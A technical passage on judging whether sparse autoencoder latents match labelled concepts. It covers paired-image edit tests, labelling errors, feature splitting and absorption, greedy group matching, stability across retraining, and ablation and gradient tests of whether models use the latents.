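Klotz and colleagues built the largest of these paired tests, for image models. For one set, they gave an image-editing model, Flux2, a bird photograph and a second picture showing the desired attribute. They instructed it to change, for example, a solid breast to a spotted one while preserving the bird's identity, pose and background. For the other set, the editing model removed all instances of one object from everyday scenes, because adding objects would have produced too many implausible scenes.

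The editor often failed. Only 2,534 of 9,000 edited scenes passed the checks, and reviewers confirmed each one. Reviewers rejected 36 percent of the scenes that an automatic classifier had passed, mostly because part of the object was still there. For the birds, 2,933 of 3,063 pairs remained, but reviewers inspected only those the classifier had flagged. In a blind recheck of unflagged pairs, they rejected about 11 percent, so a similar share of errors probably remains.

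The score uses latents that the researchers had already matched to attributes on the original photographs. For the attribute that an edit adds, a pair counts as +1 if the matched latent switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. (With a group of latents, the group is on if any of them fires.) The average over all pairs is $\Delta_{\text{add}}$, and the same average for the attribute that the edit removes is $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$. The final score is

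$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

If the latents for added attributes switched on in 40 percent of pairs and off in 5 percent, the difference would be $0.35$. If those for removed attributes switched off in 30 percent and on in 5 percent, the difference would be $0.25$, and the score would be $0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60$. Nothing is added in the scenes, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is zero for them.

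In one of their examples, the four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. The test can catch such a mismatch because a latent for tennis stays on when the editor erases the ball and leaves the court, and so contributes nothing to the score.

The statistical and paired scores did not always agree. Klotz and colleagues computed both for four autoencoder designs at six sizes and correlated them across these configurations. On birds, configurations with better matches also responded better to the edits. On scenes, the correlation was close to zero when several latents could match one object, and negative when only one could. For one design on the bird data, the matching score kept rising with size up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply, so a researcher choosing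 by correlation or F1 alone would have picked the wrong size.

These correlations compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show how often a single high-scoring match fails the edit, which someone with one autoencoder and a shortlist would most like to know.

Edits also affect some latents matched to attributes that should not have changed. On average, 21 percent of these matches switched on or off in the bird pairs and 12 percent in the scenes. The researchers consider this low, but one in five seems high for images meant to differ in a single attribute. Some of the switching is legitimate, because attributes such as a yellow crown and a yellow throat can share a latent. A response to an edit is stronger evidence when latents for unrelated attributes do not switch on the same pair.

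### Wrong labels

Labels can also be wrong, and the effect depends on whether the errors are random. Random errors lower the scores of good matches. If 5 percent of all labels are flipped, a perfect detector's correlation drops from 1 to 0.78 for class D and to 0.38 for class E, where examples wrongly labeled as members far outnumber the real members.

Systematic labeling errors create false matches. Suppose 26 percent of both members and non-members of class D are long, so length is unrelated to the class, but tired annotators marked a quarter of the long non-members as D. The length latent would then have a correlation of 0.27 with the recorded label. Similarly, if a program assigned class D by searching for keywords, a latent for those keywords will match the label better than a latent for the concept does.

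A latent can help find wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues examined one that fired on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled for grammatical acceptability. Many of the sentences labelled "acceptable" that it fired on were in fact ungrammatical. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25 percent of 1,000 labels wrong, whereas native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with 13 percent. The 25 percent figure is uncertain because the models may have made mistakes. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than a classifier trained on the original labels did, but an ordinary classifier could also find the mislabelled sentences.

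A latent can disagree with a label even when the label is correct. For "orange upperparts", three of the four top bird images in Klotz and colleagues' data were correctly labelled negative, because the orange was on the underside. The latent responded to the colour regardless of its position. For "striped breast", by contrast, one top image was striped and clearly mislabelled. You have to look at the inputs to distinguish the two cases.

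The main latent fires on 180 inputs outside class D and fails to fire on 200 inputs in it, few enough to sample and read. If half of the 180 turned out to belong to D, the latent's precision would rise from 0.82 to 0.91. A fair check also needs a sample of the 800 inputs in D on which it does fire, read by someone who can't see the label or the activation, because some of these may also be mislabelled and correcting only the disagreements can raise the score but never lower it.

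## Concepts spread over several latents or missing from the labels

If the 200 members of class D that the main latent misses are labelled correctly, another latent may fire on them. Scoring latents one at a time can't show this. In an extreme case, four latents could each fire on a different quarter of class D and on nothing else. Each would have a correlation of 0.48 with D, only slightly above the 0.41 of the latent that only tracks document length, but a detector that fires whenever any of the four does would have a correlation of 1.

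### Splitting, absorption and merging

In feature splitting, several latents share one concept, and each covers part of it. Each latent's precision stays high, but its recall is only its share of the class. Its low firing rate therefore limits its correlation with the label, even if it never fires outside the class. This limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of latents sharing the concept.

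In feature absorption, a general latent does not fire on inputs where a more specific latent fires. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent for American cities that does not fire on New York or Detroit, which have their own latents. The sparsity penalty causes this. An input about New York would normally activate both latents, but the specific one can learn to reconstruct the "American city" part as well, so that only one latent has to fire.

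The third failure is merging, where one latent responds to two concepts. Its recall can be perfect for both, but its precision suffers. The table shows all three failures for class D, with an otherwise perfect latent in each case:

| Latent | Precision | Recall | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting: one of four equal pieces | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Absorption: general latent, silent on 200 members | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
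| Absorption: specific latent for those 200 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Merging: fires on all of C and D | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Absorption lowers the score the least, but it makes the score a poor predictor of how the general latent would score on other data, because the latent's misses all come from one kind of input. If that kind made up half of class D instead of a fifth in a new dataset, recall would fall from 0.80 to 0.50 and $r$ from 0.88 to 0.69.

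Such gaps in recall are easy to overlook when researchers name a latent from the texts that activate it most. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used an autoencoder with a million latents, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each latent they tested, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it, had the model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of those activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

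Poor imitations don't seem to explain the misses. Human judges rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of actual activating texts. However, Tian and colleagues could test only about a fifth of the latents they sampled, because the rest fired too rarely or stopped firing when the texts were shortened. The share of interpretable latents with poor recall could therefore be quite different in the whole autoencoder.

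### Why a different size doesn't cure both problems

Chanin and colleagues trace merging to the reconstruction term of the loss. In their simplest experiment, an autoencoder with a single latent had to reconstruct two features, one of which occurred only together with the other. The latent learned the more common feature plus a component of the rarer one about a quarter as large. When the two features were negatively correlated, the component of the rarer one was negative. When they were independent, the latent learned only the more common feature.

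To look for the same effect in language models, they added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old latent had taken on part of a concept because the autoencoder had too few latents, its direction should shift once a new latent takes over that concept. The shifts were much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still exceeded the chance level at 65,536, the largest size tested. Absorption gets worse as autoencoders grow, so changing the size to reduce one problem worsens the other. Tian and colleagues also found that average recall on similar texts fell as autoencoders grew.

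Even an autoencoder with enough latents can merge features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 50 features, 11 of which were active on an average input. An autoencoder limited to five active latents mixed correlated features together. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a correct dictionary under the same limit, so training favored the wrong solution. Raising the limit to 11 later in training didn't fully repair an autoencoder that had started with too low a limit. They believe most autoencoders in common use have too low a limit. If so, low precision in a screen may often reflect how the autoencoder was trained more than how the model represents the concept.

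### Matching a label to a group of latents

A group search looks for several latents that cover a label together. Simply taking the three latents with the highest individual scores works badly, because they may all cover the same inputs. Klotz and colleagues therefore build the group one latent at a time, working with firings as yes/no values:

1. Mark all members of the class as uncovered, and start with an empty group.
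2. Score every latent against the uncovered members and pick the best.
3. Combine its firings with those of the group by logical OR, so that the group fires whenever any of its latents does.
4. Compute the group's F1 against the original label. If it has not risen, discard the new latent and stop.
5. Otherwise keep the latent, remove the members it covers from the uncovered set, and return to step 2, up to a maximum group size.

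For step 2, they recommend a version of F1 that favors precision. With precision $P$ and recall $R$, it is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

with $\beta = 0.5$. Later latents can add recall, but they can't remove false alarms.

Suppose the main latent has a near-copy that fires on 790 of the same 800 members of D and on the same 180 non-members. A third latent fires on the 200 members that both miss and on 20 other inputs. The main latent and its copy have the highest individual F1 scores, 0.81 and 0.80, but the copy covers no members that the main latent misses. After picking the main latent, the greedy search therefore picks the third latent, and these two together have an F1 of 0.91.

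For the four latents that split class D evenly, F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.67, 0.86 and 1.00 as latents are added one at a time. The usual maximum of three would stop the search at 0.86. Klotz and colleagues chose that maximum because their scores leveled off at three latents. With a limit of 20, half of the 312 bird attributes used five latents or fewer. Very few needed more than ten, and for those the researchers doubt that the autoencoder had learned the attribute properly.

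Group matching beat one-to-one matching for all four autoencoder designs, on birds and on everyday scenes. They also compared it with simply taking the top latents. With groups of ten on the scenes, one design scored 0.34 at 256 latents and 0.40 at 2,048, while the simple method scored 0.08 and 0.16. (These are F1 scores after subtracting an untrained autoencoder's.)

The OR rule limits which concepts the search can find. Klotz and colleagues motivate the search with "striped belly", which splits into one latent for stripes and one for the belly region. A group that fires on stripes *or* bellies would also fire on every plain belly, so this concept needs a logical AND, which the procedure doesn't try. Step 2 also counts firings on already covered members as errors, although they do no harm in the combined group. The search can therefore miss a useful latent that overlaps with earlier ones.

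### More latents, more chances to overfit

On the bird photographs, the best number of latents for group matching depended on the design:

| Design | How it limits firing | Best size |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the input | 256 |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs | 512 |
| TopK | Keeps the largest activations on each input | 2,048 |
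| JumpReLU | Learns a firing threshold for each latent | Still rising at 4,096 |

JumpReLU's one-to-one score slowly declined as the autoencoders grew, while its group score rose, as expected from splitting. On the scenes, scores mostly held steady or improved with size, perhaps because scenes contain more to represent. Klotz and colleagues still recommend moderate sizes because the larger autoencoders tended to respond less well in the paired-image tests.

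Overfitting by the autoencoder may explain part of the decline on birds. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, reconstruction error on test images increased as the dictionary grew, so the extra latents were probably fitting peculiarities of the training photographs.

The group search can also overfit. Suppose again that 1,000 latents each fire exactly once. About ten of them fire in class E by chance, each with an F1 of only 0.02 for E. None of the ten has a false alarm, so an unlimited search will collect them all if nothing better is available. The group has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.31, but no real relation to the class. Any shuffled-label test of a group must therefore repeat the whole search for every shuffle. Choosing the group on one half of the data and scoring it on the other also exposes the problem, because only about 1 percent of these latents' new firings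 would fall in E.

### Scoring the whole table

Research on disentangled representations has produced scores that summarize the full table of latents and concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied several of them to language models in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. One is the mean correlation coefficient, which takes the correlation of each concept with its most correlated latent, in absolute value, and averages these over the concepts. This is essentially the mean top correlation from the film recommender, except that they choose each latent on training data and compute its correlation on test data.

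Two others ask whether each latent predicts one concept, and whether each concept needs only one latent. Both start from a classifier that predicts each concept from all latents. Let $R_{ij}$ be latent $i$'s share of the importance for predicting concept $j$, and let $P_{ij}$ be the same numbers rescaled so that each latent's row sums to 1. With $K$ concepts and $L$ latents,

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij} \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}$$

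The disentanglement $D_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ matters for only one concept. The completeness $C_j$ is 1 if concept $j$ depends on only one latent. A latent that matters equally for classes D and E, and for none of the other three classes, has a disentanglement of 0.57. The four latents that split class D each have a disentanglement of 1, but D's completeness is below 1, which shows that the problem is splitting.

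In large autoencoders, completeness can stay high even when a concept is spread over several latents. With 4,096 latents, a concept split evenly over four still scores 0.83, and one split evenly over 64 scores 0.5. Completeness also depends on the classifier. If the classifier divides importance between two identical latents, completeness falls even though either latent would be enough to predict the concept.

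Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, so that each sentence had a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. They tested several autoencoder designs on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Disentanglement was high, meaning that most latents tracked one concept, but completeness was relatively low, meaning that most concepts were spread over many latents. When they trained classifiers on a limited number of latents, accuracy generally leveled off at about ten latents. For plain ReLU autoencoders it was still rising at 50, but those were hardly sparse, with some 40 to 50 percent of their latents active on a typical input.

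The figure of ten may partly reflect the data. The grammar expresses a domain through a list of words, such as "scientist" and "theory" for science. A latent that responded to only one of these words would look like a piece of a split "science" concept, even if it matched that word perfectly.

They also made science sentences increasingly positive in the training data, to see when the two concepts would become hard to separate. For one autoencoder design, and for classifiers trained on the labels, the mean correlation coefficient held steady until the correlation between the concepts passed 0.5. For another design, trained on differences between pairs of sentences, it held steady even when the concepts always occurred together. The classifiers still did best overall up to a correlation of 0.9, usually by a wide margin.

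### Latents without a label

As in the word example, whether a concept counts as split depends on the labels. If the four latents that each cover a quarter of class D correspond to four kinds of contract, each would have a correlation of 1.00 with the label for its kind in a data set that labels the kinds separately. With only the label "contract", each has a correlation of 0.48.

The label set also determines the share of latents that a study can call interpretable. Suppose 60 of the 4,096 latents (1.5 percent) pass the threshold for at least one of the five classes. If annotators then add labels for language, length and writing style, 400 latents (about 10 percent) might pass, although the autoencoder hasn't changed. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched latents capture unlabelled low-level or background properties that matter to the model.

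A label can also have no matching latent. For example, none of the four images that most strongly activated the group matched to "purple underparts" showed them. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such birds in the training photographs. A study should therefore report the share of labels with a matching latent separately from the share of latents with a matching label, and describe the label set alongside both figures.

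An unmatched latent plausibly tracks something unlabelled, but this claim is hard to refute because someone can always suggest another name when one fails. A fitting name is also easy to find, since unrelated properties can align by chance with a latent's ten strongest inputs, just as they can with a class of ten. A fixed list of labels misses some concepts, but a match to a listed label counts as evidence because it could have failed.

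An open search can meet the same standard if the researcher names the latent first and then tests the name on different inputs, as Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did. Annotators who can't see the activations mark which of the new inputs fit the name, and the researcher scores the latent against these labels. The new inputs include many on which the latent is inactive. The researcher should report latents that fail the test as unexplained.

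### Whether a match comes back after retraining

Training starts from random weights, so a second run of the same autoencoder can divide the same information differently among its latents. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained theirs four times, changing only the random seed. All four runs reconstructed the model's activations almost equally well, explaining 99.4 percent of the variance. Latent numbers are arbitrary, so latent 640 in one run need not match latent 640 in another. The researchers report specific latents from one run, but draw conclusions about the neutrino model only from patterns that recur in other runs.

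Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured recurrence while varying the amount of training data. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. An algorithm paired the latents of the two autoencoders so that their total similarity was as high as possible, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. A latent had a counterpart if both pairings chose the same partner. Strict recurrence also required a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

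| Training tokens | BatchTopK, counterpart | BatchTopK, strict | ReLU, counterpart | ReLU, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Finding a counterpart for a latent is weak evidence that the two represent the same concept. In one pair with middling similarity, an automated description linked the first latent to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions and code. Even the strict figures may be too high for runs with different random seeds. Two of the three example pairs have the same latent number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely unless both runs had started from the same random weights.

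Label scores changed much less than the latents did. In one ReLU configuration, classifying texts with the single best latent was 76 percent accurate after 5 million tokens and 81 percent after 500 million. A screen can therefore find a good latent for a class in every run, even if it is a different latent each time. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which individual latents often differed between random seeds, but the unstable ones fell into groups that spanned similar directions each time.

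A researcher who publishes a match can repeat the screen on a few retrained autoencoders and compare the top-scoring latents by their activations on the same inputs. Suppose three of four runs contain a latent similar to the main one, and the fourth has the four latents that split class D. The best single correlation would be about 0.79 in three runs and 0.48 in the fourth, while group matching would find class D in all four. The researcher could then report that the autoencoder reliably represents class D, usually with one latent.

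## Whether a high score shows that the model uses the feature

The main latent's correlation of 0.79 with class D comes from running inputs through the network without changing any activations. When an input belongs to D, many other quantities in the network change along with the main latent, and the later layers may respond to any of them. To find out whether the model uses the latent, a researcher has to change that latent's activation and see whether the output changes.

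### Ablation and steering

Each latent $j$ has a direction $d_j$, which is its column of the decoder matrix. The latent contributes its activation times this direction to the reconstruction. Ablation sets the activation to zero, so it changes the layer's activations $x$ to

$$x - f_j(x)\,d_j$$

Steering adds a chosen amount $\varepsilon$ of the direction:

$$x + \varepsilon\,d_j$$

Both edits leave the rest of $x$ unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Ablating the main latent subtracts $2.0\,d_j$ on the 980 inputs where it fires and leaves the other 9,020 unchanged. Steering can act on all 10,000, so it also shows what effect the latent would have on inputs where it normally does not fire. A third option, mean ablation, changes every input because it replaces the activation with its average, which is 0.196 for the main latent.

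### Two models that agree on every input

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that statistics computed from observed activations and outputs generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Two latents are enough to see why. Suppose the main latent has an exact copy, so that both are 2.0 on the same 980 inputs and zero elsewhere. Call their activations $a$ and $c$, and take two models that each output a score for class D:

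- Model 1 outputs $5c$.
- Model 2 outputs $5a$.

Both models output 10 on the 980 inputs and 0 on the rest, so all correlation and mutual information scores are the same for both. If we ablate the main latent, Model 1's output stays at 10, while Model 2's falls to 0.

Ablating the main latent could also change the output by any other amount. A model that outputs $5c + t(a - c)$ fits the same observations for any number $t$, because $a - c$ is always zero in the data. Ablating the main latent changes this model's output by $-2t$ wherever the latent fires. Held-out data can't determine $t$ as long as the two latents keep firing together.

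The general proof works the same way. Natural inputs vary along some directions in activation space but not others. We can add to the model any linear function that stays constant over the observed inputs. This changes the model's response along the directions in which the inputs don't vary, but it doesn't change any observation. If the average edit moves even partly along one of those directions, the observations don't determine its effect.

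This argument applies only if there are directions in which the inputs do not vary. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and typically more than 99.9 percent of a steering edit's length lay outside the directions in which a group varied. A large and diverse collection might vary in every direction, and the proof would then not apply. Even then, the correlation could mislead. If the main latent and its copy disagreed on ten inputs out of 10,000, a regression on both could distinguish the two models, but the main latent's own correlation would hardly change.

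The proof also treats the model as a black box, but a researcher who has the weights can compute how the output responds to any edit. Guo and colleagues consider correlations with the model's own output, whereas class D is a label from annotators. A latent can match that label even in a model whose output doesn't depend on class D.

### Gradients against correlations

The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ lists how much the output $F$ would change per unit of change in each activation. One backward pass through the network computes it for an input, and the predicted effect of ablating latent $j$ is then

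$$-f_j(x)\; d_j \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

The same backward pass covers all 4,096 latents, so someone who wants to intervene on latents has little reason to screen them by correlation just to save computation.

The gradient is exact only for very small changes. In one of Guo and colleagues' toy cases, the activation $x$ is 0 or 2 equally often and the output is $x^2/4$. The gradient predicts an average ablation effect of −1, while a regression line through the data predicts −0.5, which is the actual effect. Only real interventions can show which method predicts better in practice.

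Guo and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with one sparse autoencoder for each. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected latents with a statistical importance measure on 7,063 prompts and evaluated the predictions on 1,755 others. They compared the gradient with a probe, a regression of the output on the activations along the latent's direction at the last token. The probe's predicted change in the output is its slope times the change that ablation makes in the activation at that token.

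The table compares both predictions with the actual effects of ablating one latent at a time. The errors are average absolute errors, in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Error, gradient | Error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
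| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.31 |

The sign columns cover only ablations that had some effect. The probe does worse than a coin flip largely because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. It reads only the last token, so it predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive there. Probes on activations averaged over all tokens mostly avoid these zeros, but they still gave a different sign from the gradient in 16 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model, and typically gave effects 3 to 18 times as large.

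The gradient's predictions were almost exact for small amounts of steering, but they were off by more than half for most of the selected latents when the steering was five times the latent's highest observed activation.

The choice of method also changes which latents a researcher would pick. Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten latents by several rules, then ablated each set on prompts that had played no part in the choice. Sets chosen by gradient changed the output more than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. These are the average sizes of the effect, again in standard deviations, with a third rule that picks latents by difference in mean activation:

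| Model | Gradient | Correlation | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.17 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The comparison somewhat favors the gradient, because the gradient rule picks the set of latents with the largest predicted combined effect, which is nearly what the test measures. Correlation can pick latents whose effects cancel. Guo and colleagues also designed this comparison after seeing their earlier results. Still, it is hard to attribute such a large and consistent gap to these problems alone.

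$r$ ignores the scale of the activations, which made it attractive for matching labels but may also explain part of the gradient's lead over it. Ablating a latent with large activations makes a large edit, and the difference in means favors such latents. That could explain why the difference in means did as well as the gradient on Gemma 2 2B, though it did worse than correlation on Llama. Scale doesn't explain the whole lead, because the gradient sets stayed ahead of the correlation sets after Guo and colleagues divided each effect by the size of the edit.

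### Latents that contribute without being necessary

An ablation with no effect doesn't prove that a latent is unused. Suppose a third model outputs 5 times the larger of $a$ and $c$. Ablating either latent changes nothing, because the other takes its place, but ablating both removes the output.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a milder version of this in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is Anna. His sparse autoencoder had latents that fired far more strongly when one particular name was the answer. Ablating them reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits (the units of the model's raw scores), compared with an average preference of 3.7. The latents therefore contribute to the answer, but the model was still right on 98 percent of prompts after he ablated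 fifteen of them at once.

Munigety also reports that the more selective latents tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56. If he computed this from the fifteen latents, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.83 to −0.07. So this is weak evidence for an inverse relation, but it doesn't support the idea that the most selective latents matter most.

### A validated latent that one output ignores

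Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues' bright-clean latent had passed much stricter tests than a correlation, including matching on nuisance variables. Their neutrino model compresses each event into 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head computes the neutrino's direction from those numbers alone. Replacing the numbers with their averages moved the predicted direction by 56 degrees. Zeroing the bright-clean latent raised the angular error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents with similar firing rates. Writing typical clean-event values into events dominated by auxiliary pulses didn't change the prediction.

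The information might have been spread over many latents, so they also zeroed all 194 latents whose average activation fell steadily as the share of auxiliary pulses rose. The error changed by −0.02 degrees. This result held for three of the four autoencoders they trained. In the fourth, the group happened to include a latent that the reconstruction depended on heavily, and the output moved by about 10 degrees.

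The dense latent whose average activation rose with total charge had failed the selectivity test, but zeroing it raised the error by 15.0 degrees on bright clean events and 10.9 degrees on dim ones. This doesn't show that the direction head uses brightness, because raising the activation also increased the error, which was lowest at the latent's natural value. Any large change to this latent probably gives the head an input unlike those it was trained on. A strong ablation effect and a confirmed name therefore don't imply each other.

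Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second small network on the same 256 numbers, without changing the rest of the model. This uncertainty head predicts how large the direction error will be, as the logarithm of one plus the error in degrees. The same ablations gave very different results for the two heads:

| Latents set to zero | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
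|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean latent | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| Auxiliary latent | 0.00° | −0.06 |
| 194 latents more active on clean events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 latents more active on auxiliary events | −0.01° | −0.09 |

A change of +0.31 multiplies one plus the predicted error by about 1.36. The increase is in the expected direction, since an event should look less reliable when a sign that it is clean disappears. The bright-clean result appeared with all four autoencoders. Three of the autoencoders had an auxiliary latent, and its effect was large enough to count in only one of them.

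The activations and their match with the label were the same in both experiments, so whether a latent is "used" depends on which computation is meant. The researchers built the second head for a task in which event quality obviously matters, and it learned to use information that the direction head had not. Its results therefore don't show that the original model had been using event quality unnoticed.

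### A correlated latent that changes behavior

He and colleagues had more success with the latent for step-by-step reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation with the type of prompt was only 0.14. They didn't rely on that score. They used 1,000 training questions from GSM8K to narrow their shortlist to latents that consistently helped when steered, then fixed the choice and tested it on other questions.

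They steered only at the first step of generating the answer. The push was a multiple of the latent's typical size, applied before the function that sets negative values to zero, so that it could switch on a silent latent. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
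| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |

On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, steering lowered accuracy for four of the six models. The step-by-step prompt lowered it for all six, so steering doesn't seem to add an ability that the prompt lacks.

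A large push in any direction at the first step could disturb the model's usual short answer. Steering randomly chosen latents equally hard controls for this. If accuracy rises only when the selected latent is steered, the gain depends on that latent's direction and isn't just a result of disturbing the model. When He and colleagues also suppressed the selected latents while using the step-by-step prompt, performance dropped substantially. This is evidence that the prompt normally works partly through these latents, which steering alone can't show.

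The effect may still be narrower than "reasoning". Steered answers from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 83 tokens, compared with 17 for direct answers, so the model was writing out more of its working. Perhaps the latent only makes the model begin an explanation, and writing out the steps produces the rest of the effect. This would fit Ma et al.'s finding that words such as "therefore" activate many supposed reasoning latents. He et al. report tests of whether wording or length explains the effect, but an intervention at the first step can't by itself show whether the latent helps the model reason well or only makes it start an explanation.

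### What a label match is still good for

Many uses of a match don't require the model to use the latent. For example, a latent only has to track the label to help describe a data set or find its labelling errors. Guo and colleagues still recommend scores based on observed data for finding candidates, as long as claims about an intervention rest on evidence from that intervention. The neutrino study also suggests that latents with no effect can be useful, because they reveal information that a new output could use. When the researchers kept the 20 percent of events that the uncertainty head rated most reliable, the median direction error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees for the 20 percent with the highest total charge.

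Monitoring is another such use, because a monitor only has to fire on the right inputs. The model did not need Munigety's name latents for the task, but he could still use them to flag likely errors. They may even be more reliable for monitoring the model than for controlling it, because when he reworded the prompts or changed the names, their effects on the output weakened considerably even where their firing patterns persisted.

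However, later training may not preserve information that the model doesn't need. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared their neutrino model before and after tuning it to predict direction. Linear regression, the counterpart of a linear classifier for predicting numbers, explained 99.7 percent of the variance in total charge before the tuning and 96.0 percent after it. That loss is small, but anyone who relies on a label match for monitoring should recompute it whenever the model is retrained.
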